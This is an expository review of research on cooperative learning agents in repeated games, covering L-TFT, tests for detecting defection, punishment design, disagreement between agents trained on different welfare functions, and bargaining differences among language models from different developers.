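For the third item, the agent trains a model of a cooperative counterpart on the shared record. It also has to guess how much its actual counterpart explores. The agents in these experiments pick each action with probability proportional to exp(value / temperature), where the value is the estimated long-run reward and the temperature falls over time. If cooperating is worth one point more than defecting, an agent cooperates 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and more than 99% of the time at 0.2. A cooperative agent may therefore defect in about a quarter of rounds early in training. L-TFT tries several starting temperatures and keeps the one that best fits its counterpart's actions.

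Play proceeds in episodes of 20 rounds:

1. The agent follows its cooperative policy.
2. At the end of each episode, it tests whether its counterpart has been cooperating.
3. If the test indicates defection, the agent announces a punishment and follows its punishment policy for one episode.
4. It then returns to its cooperative policy, unless the test indicates defection again.

An L-TFT agent under punishment keeps cooperating. It does not retaliate, and it leaves the punishment out of its estimates of the other agent.

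### The test for defection

The test compares how well the two estimates explain the counterpart's moves. Suppose an agent that was learning to cooperate would by now cooperate in 90% of rounds, but the counterpart has cooperated in only 70%, so the flexible estimate is 70%. Each cooperative move adds log(0.9/0.7) = 0.25 to the evidence that the counterpart is honest, and each defection adds log(0.1/0.3) = −1.10. The average over all rounds is 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10 = −0.15, which suggests defection.

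The counterpart may just have been unlucky in its exploration, so the agent also checks how strong this evidence is. It uses the *bootstrap*, a statistical method that redraws the data at random many times to see how much the result varies. In Clifton and Riché's *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a draft of June 2020, the agent draws 50 samples, each of 20 rounds from the last 200. In the example, a sample's total is negative whenever it contains at least four defections, which happens about 89% of the time.

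The agent concludes that its counterpart is defecting if the share of samples that indicate defection exceeds a cutoff q. An agent with a cutoff of 0.55 or 0.75 would punish this counterpart, but one with a cutoff of 0.95 would not. In practice, the agent averages its last several test results to make them steadier, which delays punishment and can delay forgiveness.

### A theorem for agents that can check each other

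The June draft also contains a theorem about an easier case, *perfect policy monitoring*, in which each agent can verify whether its counterpart's actions match those the agreed algorithm would choose. The agents divide time into blocks, each with a period of learning followed by a longer period in which they use what they have learned. An agent cooperates throughout a block if its counterpart followed the algorithm in the previous block, and otherwise punishes it. After one block of punishment, the agent cooperates again.

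According to the theorem, two such agents form a learning equilibrium, and their policies converge to a pair that no small adjustment could improve by the chosen welfare function. The theorem assumes that:

- each agent gets less under punishment than under the cooperative plan, however well it responds to the punishment
- the learned policies perform almost as well as the ideal ones, and the gap closes fast enough as data accumulate
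- the effects of the starting situation fade at a steady rate, a property called *uniform ergodicity*
- rewards are bounded, and the probabilities of different situations satisfy a technical condition
- learning takes up a vanishing share of the time
- any extra reward that an agent can extract while under punishment shrinks geometrically from block to block

Clifton and Riché consider the ergodicity assumption perhaps the most serious obstacle to applying the theorem to real agents. The assumption rules out irreversible mistakes, such as a bankruptcy or a war that destroys one side.

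The assumptions also allow some defection to be profitable. Suppose a lone defector gets 0.5 per round instead of 0, and successive blocks have nearly the same length. An agent that repeatedly defects for one block and accepts punishment in the next averages (0.5 − 2)/2 = −0.75 per round, compared with −1 from cooperating. Its principal gains by deploying it, even though every assumption holds. The proof misses this because it counts only the cooperative payoff for the block in which the agent defects.

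With the standard payoffs, defecting in alternate blocks averages exactly −1, so the defector only breaks even. With the higher temptation, the formula from Jacq and colleagues for the length of retaliation gives (0.5 + 1)/(−1 + 2) = 1.5, which rounds up to two blocks of punishment. That would lower the defector's average to −1.17, making this pattern of defection unprofitable.

The October 2020 version of the paper leaves the theorem out and concentrates on agents that see only each other's actions.

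### L-TFT against three kinds of counterpart

Clifton and Riché tested L-TFT in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue player move around a grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Taking the other player's coin therefore lowers their combined score by 1, so the best joint plan is for each player to take only coins of its own colour.

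Two L-TFT agents with a cutoff of 0.95 learned to cooperate in both games. In the June version of the Coin Game, they ended up taking only their own coins, while two naive selfish learners never settled on cooperation.

A naive learner paired with L-TFT did not learn to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents ended up defecting. In the Coin Game, the naive learner earned less than it would have earned against another naive learner, but L-TFT also got very low payoffs. This was probably because the punishment came too late. The naive learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma based its moves only on the previous round, whereas L-TFT responded to a whole episode by punishing in the next one. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) discusses the related difficulty that a single early deviation can change an opponent's behaviour for a long time, so a measure of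 regret that covers only the next few rounds leaves out the later losses.

This result is consistent with the equilibrium, because the naive learner's principal gets −2 and would get −1 by deploying L-TFT. But the incentive works only if that principal understands it, and both principals are worse off until it switches.

The third counterpart was an *exploiter*, designed with knowledge of how L-TFT works. It simulates L-TFT's test on its own past actions. It cooperates if it predicts that it would fail, and otherwise takes whatever action is best for itself. Even when Clifton and Riché gave it the correct cutoff, it eventually settled on cooperation. They suggest that it had learned to expect punishment for defecting.

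### Choosing a cutoff

Real principals are unlikely to know each other's cutoffs. Clifton and Riché therefore simulated a learning game in which principal 1 deploys L-TFT with a cutoff of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.95. Principal 2 deploys one of the same three agents or an exploiter that assumes one of the three cutoffs. A cutoff of 0.55 makes an agent strict, since it punishes on weak evidence, and a cutoff of 0.95 makes it lenient. These are the average rewards over 4,000 rounds for the pairings that matter in equilibrium, with principal 1's first:

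| | Principal 2 deploys L-TFT 0.55 | Principal 2 deploys Exploiter 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1 deploys L-TFT 0.95** | −1.21, −1.06 | −1.41, −0.98 |
| **Principal 1 deploys L-TFT 0.55** | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |

No single cell is an equilibrium. If principal 1 is lenient, principal 2 prefers the exploiter, and principal 1 then prefers to be strict. If principal 1 is strict, principal 2 prefers L-TFT, and principal 1 then prefers to be lenient. In the only equilibrium, both principals randomize. Principal 1 is lenient with probability 0.88 and strict with probability 0.12. Principal 2 deploys L-TFT 0.55 with probability 0.88 and the exploiter with probability 0.12.

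In such an equilibrium, each principal must do equally well from both of its options:

- Principal 1, lenient: 0.88 × (−1.21) + 0.12 × (−1.41) = −1.23
- Principal 1, strict: 0.88 × (−1.28) + 0.12 × (−0.91) = −1.24
- Principal 2, L-TFT: 0.88 × (−1.06) + 0.12 × (−1.20) = −1.08
- Principal 2, exploiter: 0.88 × (−0.98) + 0.12 × (−1.81) = −1.08

The 0.01 difference between the first two comes from rounding the probabilities. No option outside the table does better, although an exploiter that assumes a cutoff of 0.75 does equally well for principal 2.

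Both payoffs are much closer to the −1 of full cooperation than to the −2 of mutual defection. Exploitation does not explain all of the shortfall, because two lenient L-TFT agents averaged only −1.11 each over the same 4,000 rounds, while they were still learning. Exploitation was also temporary, since every pairing averaged within 0.03 of −1 in the last ten episodes.

The standard errors are as large as 0.1, so the exact equilibrium is not reliable. The simulations ran the pairing of a lenient with a strict L-TFT agent twice, once with each principal as the lenient one, and the lenient agent averaged −1.21 in one case and −1.38 in the other. If principal 1's lenient agent had averaged −1.38 instead of −1.21, principal 1 would have preferred a strict agent against L-TFT 0.55, and both principals would have deployed strict agents with certainty.

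Averaging the mirrored results suggests a different problem, which is that principals face a Prisoner's Dilemma when choosing how strict to make their agents. Two lenient agents get −1.11 each and two strict ones get −1.24 each. In a mixed pair, the strict agent gets −1.02 and the lenient one about −1.30, so a principal does better with a strict agent whatever the other chooses. These margins are within the noise, but there is a good reason to expect them. An L-TFT agent keeps cooperating while it is punished, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma the agents play, the punisher gets 0 per round and the other gets −3. Each agent therefore gains when it punishes wrongly and loses only when the other does. If each wrongly punishes the other in a small share α of episodes, both average about −1 − α.

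### False alarms

Clifton and Riché report that the June version of L-TFT needed a fair amount of tuning to work. One difficulty in the Coin Game was that several routes to a coin can be equally short. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a cooperative counterpart would go left, but the counterpart takes an equally good route to the right. If the flexible estimate gives each route 50%, that one move counts as log(0.01/0.5) = −3.9, and it takes about six moves to the left to cancel it. To prevent this, they kept the agents' policies from becoming too certain. In the October version, they also treated actions with nearly equal values as equally likely when judging a counterpart.

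Such mistakes could matter far more outside a grid. In *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton lists punishment for falsely detected defections among the causes of conflict between intelligent agents. He gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false.

L-TFT has no guaranteed limit on how often it punishes an honest counterpart. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, provide one for agents that have agreed on a fixed probability for each action. The observer keeps a running score for its counterpart that starts at 1. After each round, it multiplies the score by

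(how often the counterpart has played this action so far) / (the agreed probability of this action)

The frequencies in the numerator come from earlier rounds, with a small correction so that none is zero. An honest player's score tends not to grow. With N players, the chance that an honest player's score ever reaches N/γ is at most γ/N, so the chance of any false alarm is at most γ, however long the game lasts.

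With two players and γ = 0.05, punishment starts when the score reaches 40. For the counterpart that should cooperate in 90% of rounds but does so in only 70%, the logarithm of the score rises by 0.15 per round on average once the observed frequencies are accurate. It reaches log 40 = 3.7 after about 24 rounds, plus the time the frequencies take to settle.

Punishment is permanent, so an honest pair still has up to a 5% chance of ending its cooperation forever. The test is also guaranteed to catch a defector only if the defector sticks to one mix of actions. A counterpart that changes its behavior could act honestly long enough to build up a very low score, then defect for a while without being detected.

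Capitaine and colleagues therefore describe a second test that judges each batch of rounds separately. A counterpart cannot carry credit from one batch to the next, and there is a limit to how much it can gain without failing the test, whatever strategy it uses. That limit would also apply to an exploiter that simulates the test. But the chance of a false alarm now grows with the number of batches. If an honest pair has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each batch, permanent punishment is slightly more likely than not to have begun after 69 batches.

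L-TFT stops punishing after an episode, so its false alarms do less damage. But neither of the new tests can simply replace the one it uses, because a cooperative learner's policy keeps changing and there is no fixed mix of actions to compare it with.

*Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (Bajaj, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test whether a counterpart is following an agreed learning rule. One rule it covers is *regret matching*, which picks each action with probability proportional to how much better it would have done in the past. Both agents keep their action probabilities fixed for a stretch of rounds, compare each other's play with what the rule prescribes, and then update. Later stretches are longer and have a narrower tolerance, which keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. The punishment for deviating is again permanent.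 The agents also converge to whatever equilibrium the original rule would have reached, which may not be good for joint welfare.

### When punishment deters, and what it costs

L-TFT's punishment lasts only one episode, so its test has to catch defectors fairly often. Suppose it catches a defecting episode with probability p. An exploiter could defect until caught and then cooperate through its punishment so that it ends on time. It would get 0 per round for 1/p episodes on average, followed by −3 for one episode, for an overall average of

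−3p / (1 + p)

This is worse than −1 only if p is above one half. At p = 0.8 the exploiter averages −1.33, but at p = 0.25 it averages −0.6. A lenient cutoff therefore needs a longer punishment.

A more serious weakness is that an L-TFT agent does not retaliate against a counterpart that has announced a punishment, and it ignores what the counterpart does in the meantime. The published algorithm does not check whether the punishment is justified. An agent that announced a punishment in every episode and always defected would apparently get 0 per round forever and leave L-TFT with −3. The experiments did not include such an agent. To fix this, the accused agent could run the test on its own actions, as the exploiter already does, and reject punishments that the test does not support. Clifton later wrote that the algorithm probably has little real-world use, and that its value lies in illustrating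 the strategic problems that designers of such agents face.

Punishing can also greatly reduce the punisher's own payoff, as it did in the Coin Game, and this loss brings no benefit if the counterpart never responds. An agent that may meet counterparts outside the agreement needs other ways of dealing with them. *A new preprint* (2025) describes a much larger rerun of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which had made tit-for-tat famous. Tit-for-tat did not win, and the best-placed entry from Axelrod's second tournament came only 16th. Researchers had trained almost all of the top fifteen strategies by reinforcement learning.

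*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) presents LAFF, an algorithm that combines adaptation with punishment. LAFF contains several strategies, each suited to a particular kind of opponent. It starts with the one that could earn the most and moves to the next if the results fall short. One strategy gives in to a stubborn opponent when doing so earns more, which would normally encourage opponents to exploit it. In the paper's version of Chicken, a driver that always goes straight gets 1 against a driver that gives in, who gets 0.25. LAFF therefore checks for signs of exploitation and, when it finds them, switches to a policy that enforces a fair outcome.

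The length of punishment follows the same logic as the formula from Jacq and colleagues, plus a safety margin. With this margin, punishment in the Prisoner's Dilemma lasts two rounds instead of one.

DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that LAFF's regret per round shrinks towards zero against opponents that follow a fixed rule with a short memory, behave arbitrarily, or learn a best response. They measure regret against a different standard for each kind of opponent. An opponent that tries to exploit LAFF accumulates regret at a steady rate.

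### Short games

These bounds hold after a finite number of rounds, unlike the theorem in the June draft. That matters for principals who cannot wait for a long-run average, though the bounds help little in a very short game.

Slow detection makes punishment a weaker deterrent for principals who discount the future. In Capitaine and colleagues' theorem, β is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now, and τ is the expected time it takes to detect a significant deviation. Cooperation is stable if

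β^τ ≥ (ū − (1 − γ)v) / (ū − u)

where ū is the highest payoff in the game, v is the payoff from the agreed plan and u is the payoff under punishment. The theorem requires payoffs between 0 and 1, so −3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes 0 and 0 becomes 1. If both agents have agreed to cooperate 90% of the time and γ is 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.60. With detection after one round, β must be at least 0.60. With detection after 24 rounds it must be at least 0.98, so the agents have to care almost as much about the next round as about this one.

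### Unknown rewards and more than two agents

L-TFT needs to see its counterpart's rewards, both to maximise the sum of both agents' rewards and to learn how to punish. The agents that Bajaj and colleagues designed also need to see their counterpart's rewards. They begin by exploring every combination of actions, as Brafman and Tennenholtz's agents do.

Brafman and Tennenholtz showed that an efficient learning equilibrium may not exist if agents cannot see each other's payoffs. Bajaj and colleagues add that in some classes of games, when payoffs are hidden, every learning algorithm leaves a principal with an arbitrarily large proportional gain from switching to another. This result need not apply to games with exactly opposed or identical payoffs, because an agent can work out the other's payoff from its own. In other games, agents may have to rely on the payoffs that principals report, and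 a principal may gain by misreporting.

Punishment is also harder to target when there are more agents. Going from two players to ten raises Capitaine and colleagues' threshold for γ = 0.05 from 40 to 200, because each extra player adds another chance of a false alarm. Detecting the counterpart that cooperates in 70% of rounds then takes about 34 rounds instead of 24, a modest delay. The bigger problem is that everybody switches to the punishment when one player fails the test, so the honest players suffer along with the defector.

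Foolproof Cooperative Learning instead directs retaliation at the defector, so each agent must learn 2N + 1 sets of action values for N players. Like the extension of Bajaj and colleagues' algorithms to many agents, it can handle only one defector at a time. Jacq and colleagues suggest treating a group of defectors as a single opponent and punishing it for longer, but they leave this to future work.

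## When principals disagree about what is fair

If two principals give their L-TFT agents different welfare functions, each agent can mistake the other's cooperation for defection and punish it, causing the conflict that punishment was meant to prevent.

### Many stable arrangements

Suppose the delivery robots of two companies keep meeting at a bridge that is too narrow for both. Each robot can give way or go ahead. This is an asymmetric version of Chicken, in which robot 1 has the more urgent deliveries:

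| | Robot 2 gives way | Robot 2 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 gives way** | 0, 0 | −1.5, 2 |
| **Robot 1 goes ahead** | 5, −1 | −10, −10 |

Robot 1 can guarantee itself at least −1.5 by always giving way, and robot 2 can guarantee itself at least −1 in the same way. Neither can guarantee itself more, because the other can always go ahead.

The *folk theorem*, a basic result about endlessly repeated games, shows that requiring stability does little to narrow the choice of outcome. Every pair of long-run average payoffs that the players can reach together, and that gives each at least its guaranteed minimum, is the result of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players follow a schedule with those averages, and if one departs from it, the other holds that player to its minimum from then on. The theorem also covers players who discount the future, if they are patient enough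 and the schedule gives each more than its minimum.

All of these schedules are therefore stable:

- Robot 1 always goes first. The payoffs are 5 and −1, which is the highest total available.
- The robots take turns, and average 1.75 and 0.5.
- Robot 1 gives way twelve times for every seven times that robot 2 does. Both average about 0.89.

Someone could defend each of them as fair. Company 2 might even ask for more than equality, arguing that its robot can force the other down to −1.5, while the other can force it down only to −1.

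Suppose company 1 deploys a robot that takes turns and company 2 deploys one that follows the twelve-to-seven schedule. The schedules must clash within 19 rounds, because robot 1's has it going ahead in at least nine of them and robot 2's has it giving way in only seven. Each robot then detects a violation and punishes it by going ahead forever. Both get −10 in every later round, far less than if both had always given way, even though each robot belongs to a stable profile. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. For a class of repeated games, it constructs agents that are optimal under two different welfare functions. When these agents are paired, each eventually earns no more than the payoff the other can force it down to.

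*Equilibrium selection* is the problem of getting all the players into the same equilibrium. Clifton and Riché note that even an agreed welfare function may not fully solve this problem, because several profiles can be equally good by that function. In their experiments, they broke such ties by rewarding policies for acting randomly where nothing was at stake, which left a single best policy.

### Four welfare functions

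The game Bach or Stravinsky is a standard example of a bargaining problem. Two players each choose a concert, and both get nothing unless they choose the same one. In the symmetric version, the first player gets 3 and the second gets 2 if both choose Bach, and the reverse if both choose Stravinsky. If they let a coin toss that both can see decide the concert, each gets 2.5 on average. No *impartial* welfare function, meaning one whose score stays the same if the players swap places, ranks any other arrangement higher.

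The asymmetric version has no such obvious answer:

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Economists have proposed several impartial welfare functions for such cases. In the table below, V₁ and V₂ are the players' payoffs, d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs at the disagreement point (both 0 in this game), and M₁ and M₂ are the highest payoffs each could get.

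| Welfare function | What it maximises | Best arrangement here | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | V₁ + V₂ | Always Bach | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | The lower of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂ | Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 |
| Nash | (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) | A fair coin toss | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Closeness of (V₁ − d₁)/(V₂ − d₂) to (M₁ − d₁)/(M₂ − d₂) | A fair coin toss | 3, 1.5 |

The egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions consider only Pareto-optimal outcomes. To check the table, suppose that with probability p both players choose Bach, and otherwise both choose Stravinsky. Player 1's average payoff is then 2 + 2p, and player 2's is 2 − p.

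- The sum is 4 + p, which is highest when p is 1.
- The lower payoff is 2 − p, which is highest when p is 0.
- The product is 4 + 2p − 2p². It is 4 at both extremes and peaks at 4.5 when p is one half.
- Player 1 could get at most 4 and player 2 at most 2, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky function gives player 1 twice as much as player 2. That also happens when p is one half.

Each of the four functions has some desirable properties, but none has all of them. One desirable property is that the choice does not depend on the units in which a player measures its payoffs. If player 2 reports payoffs on a scale three times as large, Bach is worth 4 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, and Stravinsky is worth 2 and 6. The utilitarian choice switches to Stravinsky, and the egalitarian choice becomes Bach in four fifths of the rounds. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions still select the coin toss. The utilitarian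 and egalitarian functions work only if one principal's points can be compared with another's.

A second property is that removing options nobody would pick should not change the choice. Suppose the players learn that they can choose Bach at most three quarters of the time. The coin toss is still possible, so the Nash choice does not change. But player 1 can now get at most 3.5, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky function lowers the share of Bach to 40%. This gives 2.8 to player 1 and 1.6 to player 2, so player 2 gains from the removal of options that neither function had chosen.

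It also seems reasonable that nobody should lose when more becomes available. Of the four functions, only the egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky guarantee this. For example, if Bach gave the players only 2.5 and 1, maximising the sum of payoffs would select Stravinsky. Raising player 1's reward for Bach to 4 switches the choice to Bach and halves player 2's payoff.

People's preferences do not settle what is fair either. In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft from March 2021, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues write that the experimental evidence is inconclusive about which welfare functions people prefer.

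Welfare functions do rule out some demands. If the two possible agreements paid (15, 10) and (1, 11), player 2 would prefer the second, but no impartial welfare function would rank it higher. A principal that insisted on it would only be pushing for its own advantage. With (4, 1) and (2, 2), however, each principal can cite a respectable principle of fairness for the agreement it prefers.

### What happens when separately trained agents meet

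Stastny and colleagues (2021) use the term *normative disagreement* for cases where principals have separately trained their agents on inconsistent welfare functions. They tested how much it matters in four environments. Two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one cooperative outcome that everybody can recognise. The other two are bargaining problems: a repeated, asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game and a new version of the Coin Game in which two coins appear at once. Both players must step onto the "cooperation" coin together to collect it, while only the player of the matching colour can collect the "disagreement" coin. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff but favours one player. A welfare function that penalises inequality lets the other player sometimes take its own disagreement coin.

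The researchers trained agents with LOLA, which shapes its counterpart's learning, and with *approximate Markov tit-for-tat* (amTFT), which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced in 2017. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the agent trains a pair of cooperative policies, one for each player, that together maximise a welfare function. It also trains a punishment policy that minimises its counterpart's reward.
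2. During play, it follows its cooperative policy. It compares the reward its counterpart gets from each move with what the cooperative move would have brought, and keeps a running total of the gains.
3. If that total indicates defection, it switches to the punishment policy. It simulates the game ahead to work out how long the punishment has to last, and then returns to cooperation.

Unlike L-TFT, amTFT finishes learning before it meets its counterpart, and it needs to know the counterpart's rewards in advance. The original version always maximised the sum of the rewards. Stastny and colleagues allowed any welfare function and used both the sum and an inequality-averse function that subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards.

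Self-play paired agents from the same training run, and cross-play paired agents from different runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents typically cooperated in cross-play too. The March 2021 draft gives exact figures for the repeated Bach or Stravinsky game:

| Pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, self-play | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, cross-play | 1.30 | 0.70 |
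| amTFT, both maximising the sum, cross-play | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| amTFT, both inequality-averse, cross-play | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, one of each, cross-play | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the welfare functions differ, one amTFT agent keeps choosing Bach and the other keeps choosing Stravinsky, so both get nothing in every round. A mismatch benefits neither agent, so neither treats it as defection or punishes the other, and they have no other way to respond to the disagreement.

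The LOLA result is in some ways more worrying, because those agents had no explicit welfare functions that could conflict. Nearly all of the 40 training runs ended close to (4, 1), (3, 1.5) or (2, 2), which maximise the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian functions respectively. Two principals could therefore use identical code and still deploy incompatible agents.

To compare environments, Stastny and colleagues score each outcome by

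(w(outcome) − w(disagreement)) / (highest possible w − w(disagreement))

They calculate this for each welfare function w in the experiment and keep the highest value. An outcome scores 1 if it is the best possible under at least one of the functions, and 0 if cooperation fails completely.

In the new Coin Game, two separately trained amTFT agents scored 0.82 when both maximised the sum of payoffs and 0.95 when both were inequality-averse. When one agent used each welfare function, the score depended on which player had which function: it was 0.12 one way round and 0.92 the other. This is probably because only one player benefits from a concern about equality. When that player is the inequality-averse one, it takes coins that its counterpart thinks it should leave, and the counterpart punishes it. When the other player is inequality-averse, each agent claims no more than the other is willing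 to give. Disagreement about fairness is therefore harmful mainly when each side's principle favours that side, which is also the more likely case if principals choose their own.

The games are small, and the researchers deliberately gave the agents clashing welfare functions. They also discarded some training runs, for example when an agent trained on the sum learned the egalitarian outcome instead. The experiment shows that methods known for producing cooperation can fail completely in a bargaining problem, but not how often real principals would disagree this way.

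### Agents that can change their idea of fairness

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a *norm-adaptive* agent, which can act on more than one idea of fairness depending on what it observes. Their version of amTFT receives a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one, and starts with one of them. If its counterpart seems to be following a different welfare function, it draws again at random from its set. It checks for defection and punishes only if no such disagreement explains the counterpart's behaviour. If it checked for defection first, it would punish honest disagreement.

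In Bach or Stravinsky, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets of welfare functions did not overlap. In the new Coin Game, the score of the pairing that had reached 0.12 rose to 0.69 when the inequality-averse agent became flexible, and to 0.91 when the other agent did.

A principal might conclude that its agent should accept every reasonable welfare function. The trouble is that a stubborn counterpart can take advantage of this. The March 2021 draft illustrates the problem with a simple protocol in which both agents announce the welfare functions they accept. If the lists overlap, they pick a function at random from the overlap, and otherwise each falls back on its principal's favourite. These are the payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky:

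| | Player 2 accepts only the sum | Player 2 accepts only equality | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts only the sum** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts only equality** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 accepts either** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both agents are flexible, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1.5. But if player 2 is flexible, player 1's principal can get 4 instead of 3 by insisting on the sum. If player 1 is flexible, player 2's principal can get 2 instead of 1.5 by insisting on equality. If both insist, both get nothing.

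The principals' choice between a stubborn and a flexible agent is thus another game of Chicken. In one equilibrium player 1 is stubborn and player 2 gives in, and in another the roles are reversed. In a third, each principal deploys a stubborn agent with probability 1/3. Player 1 then averages 2.67 whether its agent is stubborn (4 × 2/3) or flexible (2 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3), and player 2 averages 1.33 either way. Both agents are stubborn in one case out of nine, which results in complete failure.

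This problem does not arise in a game with no conflict of interest. If both concerts gave each player a payoff of 1, players would lose nothing by accepting either, and a principal could never gain by being stubborn.

### The limit on safe compromise

No protocol can remove the tension entirely. Suppose agent 1 always insists on maximizing the sum of payoffs and agent 2 always insists on equal payoffs, and each agent comes from an equilibrium that is optimal by its own standard. Then agent 1 cannot average more than 2 against agent 2. The egalitarian equilibrium gives principal 1 exactly 2, so if agent 1 could average more, principal 1 would gain by deviating to it, which an equilibrium rules out. By the same reasoning, agent 2 cannot average more than 1.

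The two agents can therefore get at most (2, 1), compared with (3, 1.5) from a coin toss. To do better, at least one of them has to reward the other for insisting, which makes it exploitable. This is the trade-off between robustness (cooperating with many kinds of counterpart) and exploitability. Stastny and colleagues state the limit for any two welfare functions, but their argument holds only if each agent insists on the function that favours its own side. That fits the Coin Game result, where the reversed pairing scored 0.92.

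Reaching (2, 1) would still be a large improvement on getting nothing. Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, an online essay that grew out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a rule that comes close to (2, 1). An agent following the rule accepts a worse outcome than the one it considers fair only if that outcome is also worse for its counterpart.

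In Yudkowsky's example, two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma for four rounds. Constant defection gives each a total of 8, and constant cooperation gives each 12. The first agent considers (12, 12) fair, but the second thinks that this favours the first and that (11, 13) would be fair. If the first agent accepted (11, 13), others would have a reason to adopt similarly convenient ideas of fairness. It can safely accept (10, 11), however. The second agent then gets 11 instead of the 12 it could have had by agreeing to (12, 12), so it has not gained from its different idea of fairness. The first agent gets 10 instead of the 11 it could have had by giving in, but both still do better than the 8 they would get from constant defection.

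In practice, each agent would prepare a series of offers, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), each worse for both agents than the one before. The agents then look for an outcome that both series allow. If there is none, they fall back on the equilibrium without cooperation.

In a reply to the essay, Stuart Armstrong suggested that each agent should get what the other considers fair for it. This would give (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). In Bach or Stravinsky it would give (2, 1), the limit derived above. The agents could produce those payoffs by both choosing Bach in a third of the rounds, both choosing Stravinsky in another third, and choosing different options in the rest.

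Armstrong's version is weak because an agent's demands no longer affect its own payoff. A slightly spiteful agent could therefore claim more to lower its counterpart's payoff without losing anything itself, and even a small error could change what an agent demands. Yudkowsky's version imposes a penalty for each step away from the fair outcome, which makes honesty strictly better. How large the penalty must be depends on the population. If some agents accept bad deals, other principals can gain by skewing their agents' ideas of fairness, unless they lose more against everyone else. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) extends the idea to games with any number of players by giving each player a set of outcomes that it does not consider exploitative.

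Both versions assume that the agents know each other's payoffs and can tell what the other side considers fair. They also take each agent's view of the fair outcome as given, so they deal with disagreement about fairness without determining who is right.

### Is the real problem not knowing one's partner?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has questioned whether equilibrium selection is the right way to describe the difficulty. In reply to an online post by Clifton about the problem, Shah argued that an agent's best behaviour depends heavily on who its partner is, and that an agent which is wrong about its partner can do arbitrarily badly. He saw choosing different equilibria as just one way of being wrong. If principals could coordinate well enough to remove all uncertainty, he argued, they might as well deploy a single agent for everybody. He added that the results should be fairly good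 if even one agent knew its partner well, since that agent could, for instance, give in to a threat it knew for certain would be carried out. He also worried that reasoning about equilibria encourages solutions that work only for ideal agents.

Clifton agreed that uncertainty about the partner is the broader problem, but replied that principals who design AI agents, unlike strangers, can coordinate before deployment so that their agents know the important facts about one another. They could agree only on how their agents will bargain in the most dangerous encounters, without building a single agent or settling every detail. This agreement would include which welfare function ranks the proposals and how the agents form beliefs about private information, since differing priors can also lead to conflict. Clifton added that even ideal agents need a rule for selecting an equilibrium, because no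 behaviour is optimal regardless of what the other players do.

Shah's objection is strongest for agents that meet without prior arrangement. A turn-taking robot that could recognise a twelve-to-seven robot would at least avoid endless crashes. But recognising the other agent does not remove the conflict of interest. In the table of stubborn and flexible agents, an agent that recognises a stubborn counterpart does best by giving in, so a principal that expects this will deploy a stubborn agent. Principals can prevent this by making an agreement before deployment and keeping to it.

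It is also unclear how much principals can agree on. The March 2021 draft predicts that full coordination will become intractable as systems grow more complex, and calls for methods that capture most of the benefit with little communication. Even under the simple protocol of overlapping lists, principals will prefer different odds for the random draw.

### Do language models from different developers disagree?

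Language models have no explicit welfare function, but their developers train them separately, as the principals in these experiments did, and models from different developers bargain differently. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 games. In ultimatum games, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% of the pot, compared with a human average of about 40%, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. In the Nash demand game, two players each name a share, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than the whole. Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41%, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more.

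Such differences need not cause failures. When models from different developers played each other, their average demands were between 32 and 51% of the pot. Even two models at the top of that range would together demand only about 2% more than the pot on average, while two at the bottom would leave about a third of it unclaimed. The study also found no link between how much a model demands and how often it cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a principal cannot predict one from the other.

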